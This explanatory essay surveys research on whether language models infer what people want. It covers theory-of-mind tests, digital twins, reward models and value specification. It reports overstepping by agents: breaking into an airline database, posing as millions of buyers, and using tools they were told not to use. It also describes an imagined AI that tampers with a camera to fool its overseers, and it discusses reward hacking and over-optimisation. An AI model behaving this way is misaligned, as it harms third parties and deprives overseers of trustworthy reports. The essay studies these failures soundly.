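A game avoids some of the problems with familiar stories. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues assigned a profession to each of two copies of a model and showed both the same four words. The copies had to choose the same word without communicating. For example, one copy might be a doctor and the other a gardener, and the words might be "stethoscope", "spade", "gloves" and "money".

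- If each knows the other's profession, "gloves" is the natural choice because it suits both.
- If only the doctor knows who her partner is, she should choose "spade". The gardener has no reason to think of stethoscopes.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose "money".

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly all games of the first two kinds. Most of the 13 smaller models made it in only 20 to 30% of games where one player had more information than the other. When neither player had any information about the other, even Gemini did poorly unless the instructions told it to consider what its partner knew. Weaker models often treated their own information as if their partner had it too.

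Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because Rocca and colleagues used it to write the scenarios, so the game was partly built around the words it tends to treat as obvious. An agent also coordinates easily with a copy of itself, as the self-play cooks in Overcooked showed. But the weaker models were also paired with copies of themselves, and they mostly failed.

### Stating a belief and using it

A model can describe someone's state of mind correctly and then ignore it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

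1. Is Mary aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The stories are easy for people, since Gu and colleagues kept only those on which all three human checkers agreed. The results below cover six of the 21 models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
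|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model consistently made the same mistake, treating Mary as if she had read the story. In another example, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When asked to reason step by step, it still gave that answer, because its reasoning left out whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

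This mistake would also make an assistant misjudge what people want. If it assumed Mary knew about the mould, it would have to conclude that she didn't mind it, and might not warn her.

Models often have this knowledge but don't use it. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer to the first question, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. With the same reminder, GPT-4o still scored only 42.2% on judgement.

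Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested other remedies on three small open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, and a little training on answered questions brought it to 69.7%. Putting answered examples in the prompt worked nearly as well for behaviour (66.0%) but lowered the model's judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had learned a general rule about what people know would presumably have improved on both behaviour and judgement.

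Scores also depend heavily on how researchers ask and score the questions. On the same stories, Llama-3.1-8B got 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement in Gu and colleagues' earlier test, but 28.9% and 26.2% in Saxena and colleagues' test. A ten-point gap between two models on such a test may therefore mean very little. The gap between stating a belief and using it is much larger and appears in both studies, although GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may have closed some of it.

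### Predicting people in experiments

Real people's choices are a better test of a model than those of invented characters, who want whatever their author decides. In the largest such test, *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote out each experiment in ordinary language. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, extra training on the choices of 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

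The measure was the same kind of penalty used in training, here with natural logarithms. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the person's real choice. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56, or about 57%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, or about 56%, so a general text predictor did nearly as well as the psychologists' models.

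Centaur also did well when an experiment differed from the versions it was trained on. In one experiment, people chose between options with uncertain rewards. Centaur was trained on versions with two options and could still predict people's choices among three. Its penalty was 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the psychologists' model.

The extra training added roughly 100 million parameters, an increase of about 0.15%. At 16 bits each, they take up about 200 megabytes, which is an upper limit on the conditional complexity of Centaur given Llama. The limit is probably very loose, since trained parameters usually compress well.

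Critics doubt that Centaur understands what the participants were trying to do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks with the instructions either removed or replaced by an order to always choose the letter J. In both cases it still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really follow instructions.

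The order to choose J is a poor test of prediction, because the people in the data never received it and a good predictor would go by what they were doing. In another, more damaging test, Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of keys each person had pressed, and Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks. So some of its success must come from habits such as repeating or alternating keys, which reveal little about what anyone wanted. Centaur did predict better with the full text, so it was using more than those habits.

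Other objections concern whether Centaur works like a mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about somebody else. Both objections may be right, but a machine could infer what people want without a human memory, and continuing a story about somebody else is close to what an assistant has to do.

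### Predicting one person rather than another

Predicting what people tend to choose is easier than predicting how one person differs from the next. A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues made twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, background, economic preferences and reasoning. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared each person's answers with their twin's.

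They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
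|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person achieved nearly nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers. The 500 answers added 0.014, and the twins were not significantly more accurate than a model given only 14 facts, such as age, sex and political party. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins also tended to be more rational than the people they represented, which is a milder version of the fault that made the pure optimiser in Minecraft a poor model of human builders.

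The twins have less room for improvement than their accuracy figures suggest, because people don't answer consistently either. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which describes the data behind the twins, reports that people who answered an earlier set of questions twice gave matching answers 81.7% of the time on a similar measure. The questions were different, so this isn't an exact ceiling for the new studies.

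Joon Sung Park and colleagues had earlier made twins from two-hour interviews and reported much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues explain that the earlier project calculated its correlations across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. If almost everyone likes holidays more than parking fines, a model that predicts only this will agree well with each person's answers across the two questions, even though it can't predict who likes holidays more than their neighbour does.

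*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a thought experiment. Randomly shuffling digital twins' answers among the people they represent leaves every average unchanged but removes all information about individuals. In the paper's tests, twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. Newer models and more detailed personal information improved some measures but didn't reliably solve the problem.

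*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a test in which language models received 20 of a person's moral choices and had to predict others. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement in the predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices correctly predicted 82% of the rest, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples evidently contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. The small network had no information about people in general, but it had the advantage of being trained only to fit one person's pattern.

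### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Relatives predict patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time, which leaves a machine much room to do better. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), asked GPT-4 to predict whether a patient would choose a kidney that might come sooner or one that might work longer. It was right 75.5% of the time when given one of the patient's earlier choices, and 80.0% when given five.

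Those figures look better than the relatives', but the 605 patients were synthetic, with choices that Cheng and colleagues generated from a statistical model of real patients' answers. Apart from random noise, those choices depend on the same few factors, weighted the same way every time. A real patient may also be frightened, or remember what happened to an uncle. The questions also differ from those put to relatives. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that more than 90% of the relatives' questions concerned treatment to save or sustain life. A fair comparison would have a relative and a model predict the same real patient's answers.

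Some ethicists want to train a model on a patient's messages and other writing, so that it could predict which treatment she would want if she lost the ability to decide. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that this is pointless whether or not her writing mentions the treatment she would want. If it does, her family and doctors can read it. If it doesn't, the model will rely on what people like her usually want and present that as her own view.

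Someone's writing could contain hundreds of faint clues, none of them about ventilators, that no relative would have time to put together. A model that could combine them would be neither useless nor redundant. But having 500 answers to combine helped the digital twins very little, so Marchegiani's objection seems mostly right at present.

### Whether understanding people rises with general capability

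If inferring wants is just one part of general capability, models that improve at other things should get better at inferring wants too. That has happened on the easiest questions. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when asked whether Mary knew about the mould, and nearly all the larger models that followed scored above 95%. In the game with four words, the most capable model won easily.

Progress in using that knowledge has been erratic. GPT-5 scored the same as Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, on predicting behaviour. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 84.1%, but the finished version, o1, scored 58.8%. Newer models also aren't reliably better at telling one person from another.

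Reasoning models offer a more specific test, because developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. If skill at solving problems carries over to understanding people, this training should help with both. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base network as DeepSeek-V3, which makes them a useful pair. R1 did better than V3 on a broad set of theory-of-mind questions (80.1% against 76.3%), but worse on questions about conversations (74.9% against 78.2%) and much worse on nested beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol knows (54.9% against 69.4%).

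Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can make models worse at social questions. On nested beliefs, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. A length limit may explain part of this. Where they could, the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English). R1's errors on nested beliefs were concentrated around that length, so it may sometimes have run out of space before it could answer. When they stopped a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. The improvement could have come from the shorter reasoning itself, or only from ensuring that the model gave an answer.

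Training directly on theory-of-mind questions also gives mixed results. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that a small model trained this way with reinforcement learning improved on the kind of test it practised but not on others. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) chose data without obvious shortcuts and had the models reason before answering. Reinforcement learning then beat ordinary training by 6% in accuracy, and by 10% on questions about nested beliefs.

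So training on mathematics and code doesn't seem to destroy a model's understanding of people, but it doesn't reliably improve it either. None of these comparisons isolates the effect, because R1 and V3 differ in other parts of their training, and the two versions of Qwen3-8B are the same network with reasoning switched on or off. A cleaner experiment would test how well one base model predicts real people's choices before and after training on only mathematics and code.

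Whatever that experiment found, every model here was first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Their success is good evidence that understanding people doesn't need a special learning method, since the method that teaches a model chemistry also teaches it that people like to sleep before interviews. But it doesn't rule out a need for separate data, because human text supplied that data from the start. A general system that became powerful through simulation and self-play alone might predict people poorly, as Leela did.

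### When the request leaves things out

Answering questions about Mary is easier for a language model than running an errand for her. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or a payment system, so it can act on a request as well as discuss it.

Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (July 2026), propose measuring how agents handle what a request leaves unsaid. The Genie coefficient would be the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the agent did. They distinguish two ways of going wrong:

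- A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, misreads the request. Asked for coffee, it buys a coffee plantation.
- A "golem" genie delivers what the user meant but does harm on the way. Asked to book a seat on a full flight, it breaks into the airline's database and forces a reservation.

They exclude ordinary mistakes, such as fetching sales figures for the second quarter instead of the third, and cases where an outsider has tricked the agent.

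To measure this, they suggest giving agents realistic tasks in a sealed-off copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that no one could complete honestly. The same request would appear in several contexts that call for different responses. Testers would judge an agent by its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also penalise stalling and excessive questions, since an agent could otherwise avoid failures by never acting.

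The weighting could easily decide which agent looks safer. Suppose one agent misreads 10 errands out of 100 and brings back beans, at a harm of 1 each. Another completes all 100, but on two of them it takes the cup from a stranger, at a harm of 20 each. The second agent has fewer failures, but its weighted score is 40, compared with 10 for the first.

Schneier and Raghavan offer a proposal but no scores, and they leave human judges to decide what is reasonable. They mention research in which agents under pressure used tools they had been told not to use, but those rules were explicit, so the agents had no unstated wish to infer. In a smaller example, a user asked ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that didn't rhyme. The poems nearly always rhymed, although ChatGPT could correctly point out the rhymes when asked. An older model without the same training in pleasing human raters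 had no trouble with the request. A model can therefore fail to do what a user asks even when it has all the knowledge it needs.

For this reason, it is useful to separate the two kinds of genie. Buying a plantation suggests that the agent has a poor model of what the user wants, and better desire inference would help. Breaking into the airline's database might have the same cause if the agent failed to realise that the user would object, but she might not object. In another of Schneier and Raghavan's examples, an agent buys a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers in an online queue. Its user could be delighted with the ticket, in which case the agent would have understood exactly what she wanted but still pushed other people who wanted tickets out of the queue.

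## Turning a model's knowledge of human wants into a usable measure

An agent that compares many plans needs a score for each one. If language models already predict fairly well what people want, perhaps developers can get that score by asking a model. Matthew Barnett made a similar argument on LessWrong in 2023, and commenters disputed at length whether the older arguments about human values had failed.

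### Barnett's argument

Barnett distinguished understanding what people value from value specification, which requires an explicit function that represents those values. A system that understands people's values could still lie about them or say nothing, so its understanding doesn't automatically give developers the function. He treated getting a machine to care about the function as a further problem.

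Barnett argued that GPT-4 had brought developers much closer to having the explicit function. It answered questions about ethical problems in plain words, about as reasonably as an average person would. He expected later models to do the same for images and other kinds of input. A developer could then describe outcomes to the model, ask whether each one was good, and use the model's answers as the function.

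Barnett's essay was aimed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked. He claimed that people there had expected the explicit function to be hard to get, and he asked readers not to take him as saying that anyone there had expected AIs to fail to understand human values. As evidence for his claim, he quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which fills a cauldron until the room floods, a fairly realistic picture of AI.

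These quotations support Barnett's narrow point, his suspicion that MIRI's researchers had expected machines to understand language only just before they became extremely powerful, which would have been too late to help. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that language ability had arrived earlier than the two of them predicted.

Yudkowsky repeated the point of his preface, that the Outcome Pump story concerned what has to get into a machine's preferences, not what a machine could understand. In a 2024 comment he put the necessary information at more than a hundred bits and less than a billion, perhaps a few tens of thousands. He used 13,333 bits as an example and allowed that people might be able to supply them by answering that many yes-or-no questions. He thought the hard part was making a machine act on the information, which is a question about motivation. He and Barnett disagreed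 less about specification itself than the tone of their exchange suggests.

Soares disagreed with Barnett about specification itself. He thought the hard part was to name something that stays good when a powerful machine pursues it as far as it can. A model may know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he considered that the easy part. In his view, ordinary people can't directly name such a thing either, so a model that matches them hasn't solved the problem.

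Barnett asked Soares to name something people could do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted it would come up with an indirect goal, such as doing what people would want after much more thought. Soares admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind, and the exercise does seem to test originality more than moral judgement.

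### A very short instruction

One commenter restated the dispute in terms of how many bits it takes to specify human values. If those values are complex, a machine is very unlikely to end up with them by chance. But a program can now refer to what GPT has learned in very few bits, using a line of code that queries GPT about what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side.

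A defender of MIRI answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and can't take in all the details of a plan, whereas developers can build a language model into the system that does the planning. That is a real advantage, but the comparison still shows that the length of the instruction matters much less than the quality of the answers. Someone else pointed out that an instruction to ask GPT what Sam Altman thinks is good would be just as short.

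Another commenter attributed much of the disagreement to the difference between the values people state and those they would reach after long reflection. GPT-4 could supply the stated values. The commenter thought that working out the reflective ones, which could depend on ideas nobody has had yet, would be about as hard as original science and far beyond GPT-4.

Barnett replied that a machine with a limited job doesn't need to know people's reflective wants. To cure cancer without killing the patients, it needs to recognise side effects that almost anyone would object to. Yudkowsky himself had recommended building machines for limited tasks first. This is Barnett's best argument because it relies only on widely shared wants, which are the easiest to get right.

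However, good judgement in one model doesn't guarantee good judgement in a system built from many copies of it. A critic imagined using language models to imitate a very large organisation. In this scenario, the team putting out a house fire doesn't know that a grandmother is inside, so it collapses the building to smother the flames. Every member of the team would have rejected the plan if it had known about her.

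### Getting a true report out of a model

Even a single model might have the relevant fact and leave it out of its answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how this could happen with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond:

1. One network predicts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions.
2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good.
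3. The AI searches for the actions whose predicted video people will rate most highly.

Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the network must somehow represent the tampering. So the developers add a reporter, a part that uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence.

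Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the network's own representation of events into human terms. For example, if the network tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the room. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them.

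The same thing could happen with a question about wants. Suppose a family asks whether an elderly man would be happy in a certain care home. One reporter's answer might depend on whether he would be happy, and another's on whether his daughter would think so after watching a video of him there. The two answers would usually agree. But if an AI chooses the home that scores highest on the second reporter's answer, it may pick one that makes its residents smile for visitors even if they are unhappy.

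Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of collecting better training data. Someone could tamper with the camera in ways other people would miss, then supply the correct answers. That would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an exceptionally thorough one. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but the network might still rely on things neither had discovered. People could even adopt the network's way of modelling the world, but it might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data isn't enough and that developers also need a way to make training favour the translator.

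This is an argument about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, so they don't estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator. Still, a language model is first trained to predict what people write, which is close to what a human simulator does. GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions therefore don't show which kind of reporter it is, because either kind would give them.

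### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Developers usually don't rely on a chatbot's spoken opinion as their measure. They train a reward model, which is often a language model adapted to output a single number:

1. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request.
2. A person, or another AI, picks the better one.
3. The reward model gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), which imply a probability that the person would prefer A:

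   P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

4. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people really made more probable.

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives A a probability of 0.82. The penalty is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the option the person picked, with its sign reversed. It is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if they picked B, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probability or the penalty.

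This is the noise formula from inverse planning, applied to two options with β set to 1, so it also treats every mistake as random. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the formula counts confidence as something they want.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. A system that searches for high scores will tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, which is called over-optimisation.

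In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges, and trained other reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised against the imitations and checked the results with the gold model. The gold model's score followed a regular pattern, first rising and then falling as optimisation increased.

The amount of optimisation, K, measures how far a system's behaviour has moved from its starting point. A simple way to optimise is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The usual formula for K is then ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. In the 2022 study, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of K before it began to fall.

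Gao and his colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how this depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one. They prove, for a simplified model, that the improvement in true quality can be no greater than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. More data lets developers safely optimise harder, but only very slightly.

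To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to produce up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained much smaller reward models on them. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests and found the best gold score that each reward model could achieve by picking among them. The results closely followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to it, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 40%, and doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

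For the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M rather than its square root fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The simplified model also assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for a network that generalises. Another reward model judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people would have liked them.

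Optimising an imperfect score sometimes does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every answer correctly. The paper also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who identified conditions under which true quality keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers as optimisation continues. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the kind of behaviour that optimisation selects.

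*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. Language models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses the comparisons themselves instead of a separate reward model, get worse in a similar way when developers optimise them far enough.

### How accurate a measure has to be

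Barnett's standard was the judgement of an average person. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows why high average accuracy may not be enough for a strong optimiser. In the paper's example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction, and the trains crash only if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
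| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The learned score is right about three settings out of four. Suppose an optimiser chooses each setting with probability proportional to exp(k × score), where k is its power. The chance of a crash is then 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and over 99% when k is 50.

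Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a single misjudged outcome can be enough to lead a strong optimiser to the worst outcome, however many outcomes there are. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, so a score could be right about 99.9% of them and still have this effect. This doesn't mean that training would produce such a score. Many errors are harmless because they make a bad outcome look slightly less bad, or a good one slightly worse. But one badly overrated outcome is enough to mislead an optimiser that searches widely enough to find it.

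One remedy is to optimise less. A quantiliser picks at random from its best-scoring options instead of taking the top one. If it chose among the top 10% of the 1,024 settings, and only one of those led to a crash, it would crash about 1% of the time, but it would also usually miss the best setting.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by measuring how many bits of information a fixed goal that scores only outcomes contains about what its designer wants. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with such a goal causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information. A less capable agent is safer. A robot controlled by a random network falls over, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random score could rearrange the world to raise that score. In their model,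 limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

Designers don't have to type in all of this information, because a language model's training text contains much of it. The one-line instruction to ask GPT gives access to that information, but only to what GPT's answers contain. Restraining a very strong optimiser also requires answers about situations nobody has written about.

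### Writing preferences down as principles

Researchers can estimate how much must be added to a language model by compressing people's choices into a few sentences. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgements to the principles:

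1. A language model sees pairs of answers, along with the one people preferred, and suggests principles that could explain each choice.
2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to the data, and the program keeps those that best match people's choices.
4. A language model reads the final list and tries to reproduce choices it hasn't seen.

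They tested this on a data set of ordinary human preferences, using 65 comparisons to find the principles and another 65 to check them. GPT-4o did about as well without any principles as with them, so it needed almost no added information for this purpose. But its developers had already trained it on similar human preferences, which supplied some of the information it used.

The researchers then reversed every choice in the data, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices on its own, and with 66% when given a list of principles drawn from the reversed data. The list helped, but it was a poor summary of the data. A shorter instruction, to reverse every choice GPT-4o would normally make, would have scored 73%.

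*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with six combinations of models on three data sets, using up to 30 principles. At 80 characters each, 30 principles would take about 19,000 bits. A language model given the list reproduced 64.5% of people's choices, and improving the principles raised this to 65.5%. Random guessing would score 50%. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, since people comparing the same two answers often disagree.

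The 19,000 bits also depend on the language model that applies them. When Clifford and colleagues took a majority vote of the original principles on each pair, the result matched the language model's verdict only 73% of the time. A list might include both accuracy and brevity without ranking them, so the language model has to decide which matters more. Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when one model judged twice. The principles therefore supplement a particular model and would work differently with another.

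Compression also mixes people's values with their habits. Findeis and colleagues found that people often chose answers that were "overly lengthy". In one large data set, a principle favouring such answers applied to nearly every comparison and matched people's choices in 57% of them. Few people would say they value needless length. Including the principle makes a constitution better at predicting choices, but it also rewards an optimiser for padding its answers. One advantage of a written constitution over a reward model is that a person can read the principle and delete it.

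### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Some critics think that collecting more comparisons, or compressing them better, misses the main problem. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences in their place. They attribute three assumptions to this approach: that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe.

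The first assumption is the easiest to doubt. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to what people expect to get). Someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to. A reward model trained on the choices of the friend who orders coffee late at night would learn that she likes coffee, even if she values her sleep more.

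Combining many people's preferences causes another problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies the view that an AI serving several people should maximise their combined preferences, and argues against treating preferences as fundamental at all. Under the pairwise formula, if 60% of people always prefer long answers and 40% always prefer short ones, the reward model would score long answers about 0.4 higher, just as it would if everyone slightly preferred them. An optimiser using that score would give everybody long answers. Findeis and colleagues found that people born in one region favoured concise answers, while people born in another favoured more detailed ones.

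*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, objects even to coherent, widely shared preferences, arguing that evolution shaped them for survival in small groups and that they often lead large modern societies towards dysfunction. That may be true of some preferences, but somebody would have to decide which to overrule, and people disagree about that at least as much as about what they want.

People's choices are still useful evidence despite these criticisms. A doctor learns a lot from what a patient asks for without assuming that the request settles what is good for the patient. Developers go wrong when they treat the score as identical to what it is meant to measure, and they are more likely to do this when they no longer consult people directly. Ahmed and colleagues warn that researchers are replacing human judges with language models and synthetic data, which could leave people fewer ways to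 contest the values AI systems learn. If one model writes the answers and a similar model scores them, an error both models share about what people want will raise the score, with no human judge to object.

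## Whether a system that knows what people want will act on it

Even if developers solved all these problems and had a score that was right about what people want in every case, a system could calculate that score perfectly and still choose its actions by a different one. It would then take people's wants into account only when they affected that other score.

### How a fraudster uses what he knows

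Someone who knows what a person wants can use that knowledge to help her or to exploit her. A widow's son knows that she misses her grandson, likes to feel useful and hates to seem suspicious, and he uses this to choose her birthday present. A fraudster who phones her works out the same things within minutes, then tells her that the police are holding her grandson and that £5,000 will get him out.

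In decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which is a sum over the possible outcomes:

value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

P stands for the agent's beliefs about what each action will lead to, and U is its utility function. Suppose a fraudster and a woman's son both think there is a 60% chance that a call would get her to pay. If the payment is worth +5,000 to the fraudster and −5,000 to her son, the call has an expected value of +3,000 for the fraudster and −3,000 for the son. The fraudster therefore makes the call and the son does not, even though their beliefs are identical.

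The fraudster's knowledge of what she wants enters the formula only through P. If he got better at reading people, P might rise from 60% to 80%, which would make the call even more attractive to him. Rob Bensinger made the same point in a 2013 essay about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. The formula shows that knowing what someone wants doesn't guarantee a matching goal, but it doesn't show how often a training method that produces the knowledge will also produce the goal.

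### What selection leaves open

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that understanding people gives an AI no reason to share their goals. They expect current methods to produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. Training rewards behaviour, so any drive that leads to the rewarded behaviour can earn a high score.

*Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to the book, illustrates this with an experiment on beetles. In the late 1970s Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups whose numbers grew slowly. A person trying to slow a group's growth might have chosen to eat less, but none of the beetles did. Some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred to eat larvae.

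The supplement also discusses a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a machine learning researcher, to give a superintelligence the single goal of finding simple explanations for what it observes. He expected such a machine to value people because they produce science and art. But the machine could achieve this goal far better by building devices that each turn a short seed into complicated data, and then revealing the seeds. The data would look patternless but have very low Kolmogorov complexity. The machine might know that people would find this pointless, but its goal would give it no reason to stop.

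Both examples show that selecting for a result need not produce the motive a person would have for pursuing it. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the beetles had no concept of restraint for natural selection to act on.

### Whether early concepts make good motives likelier

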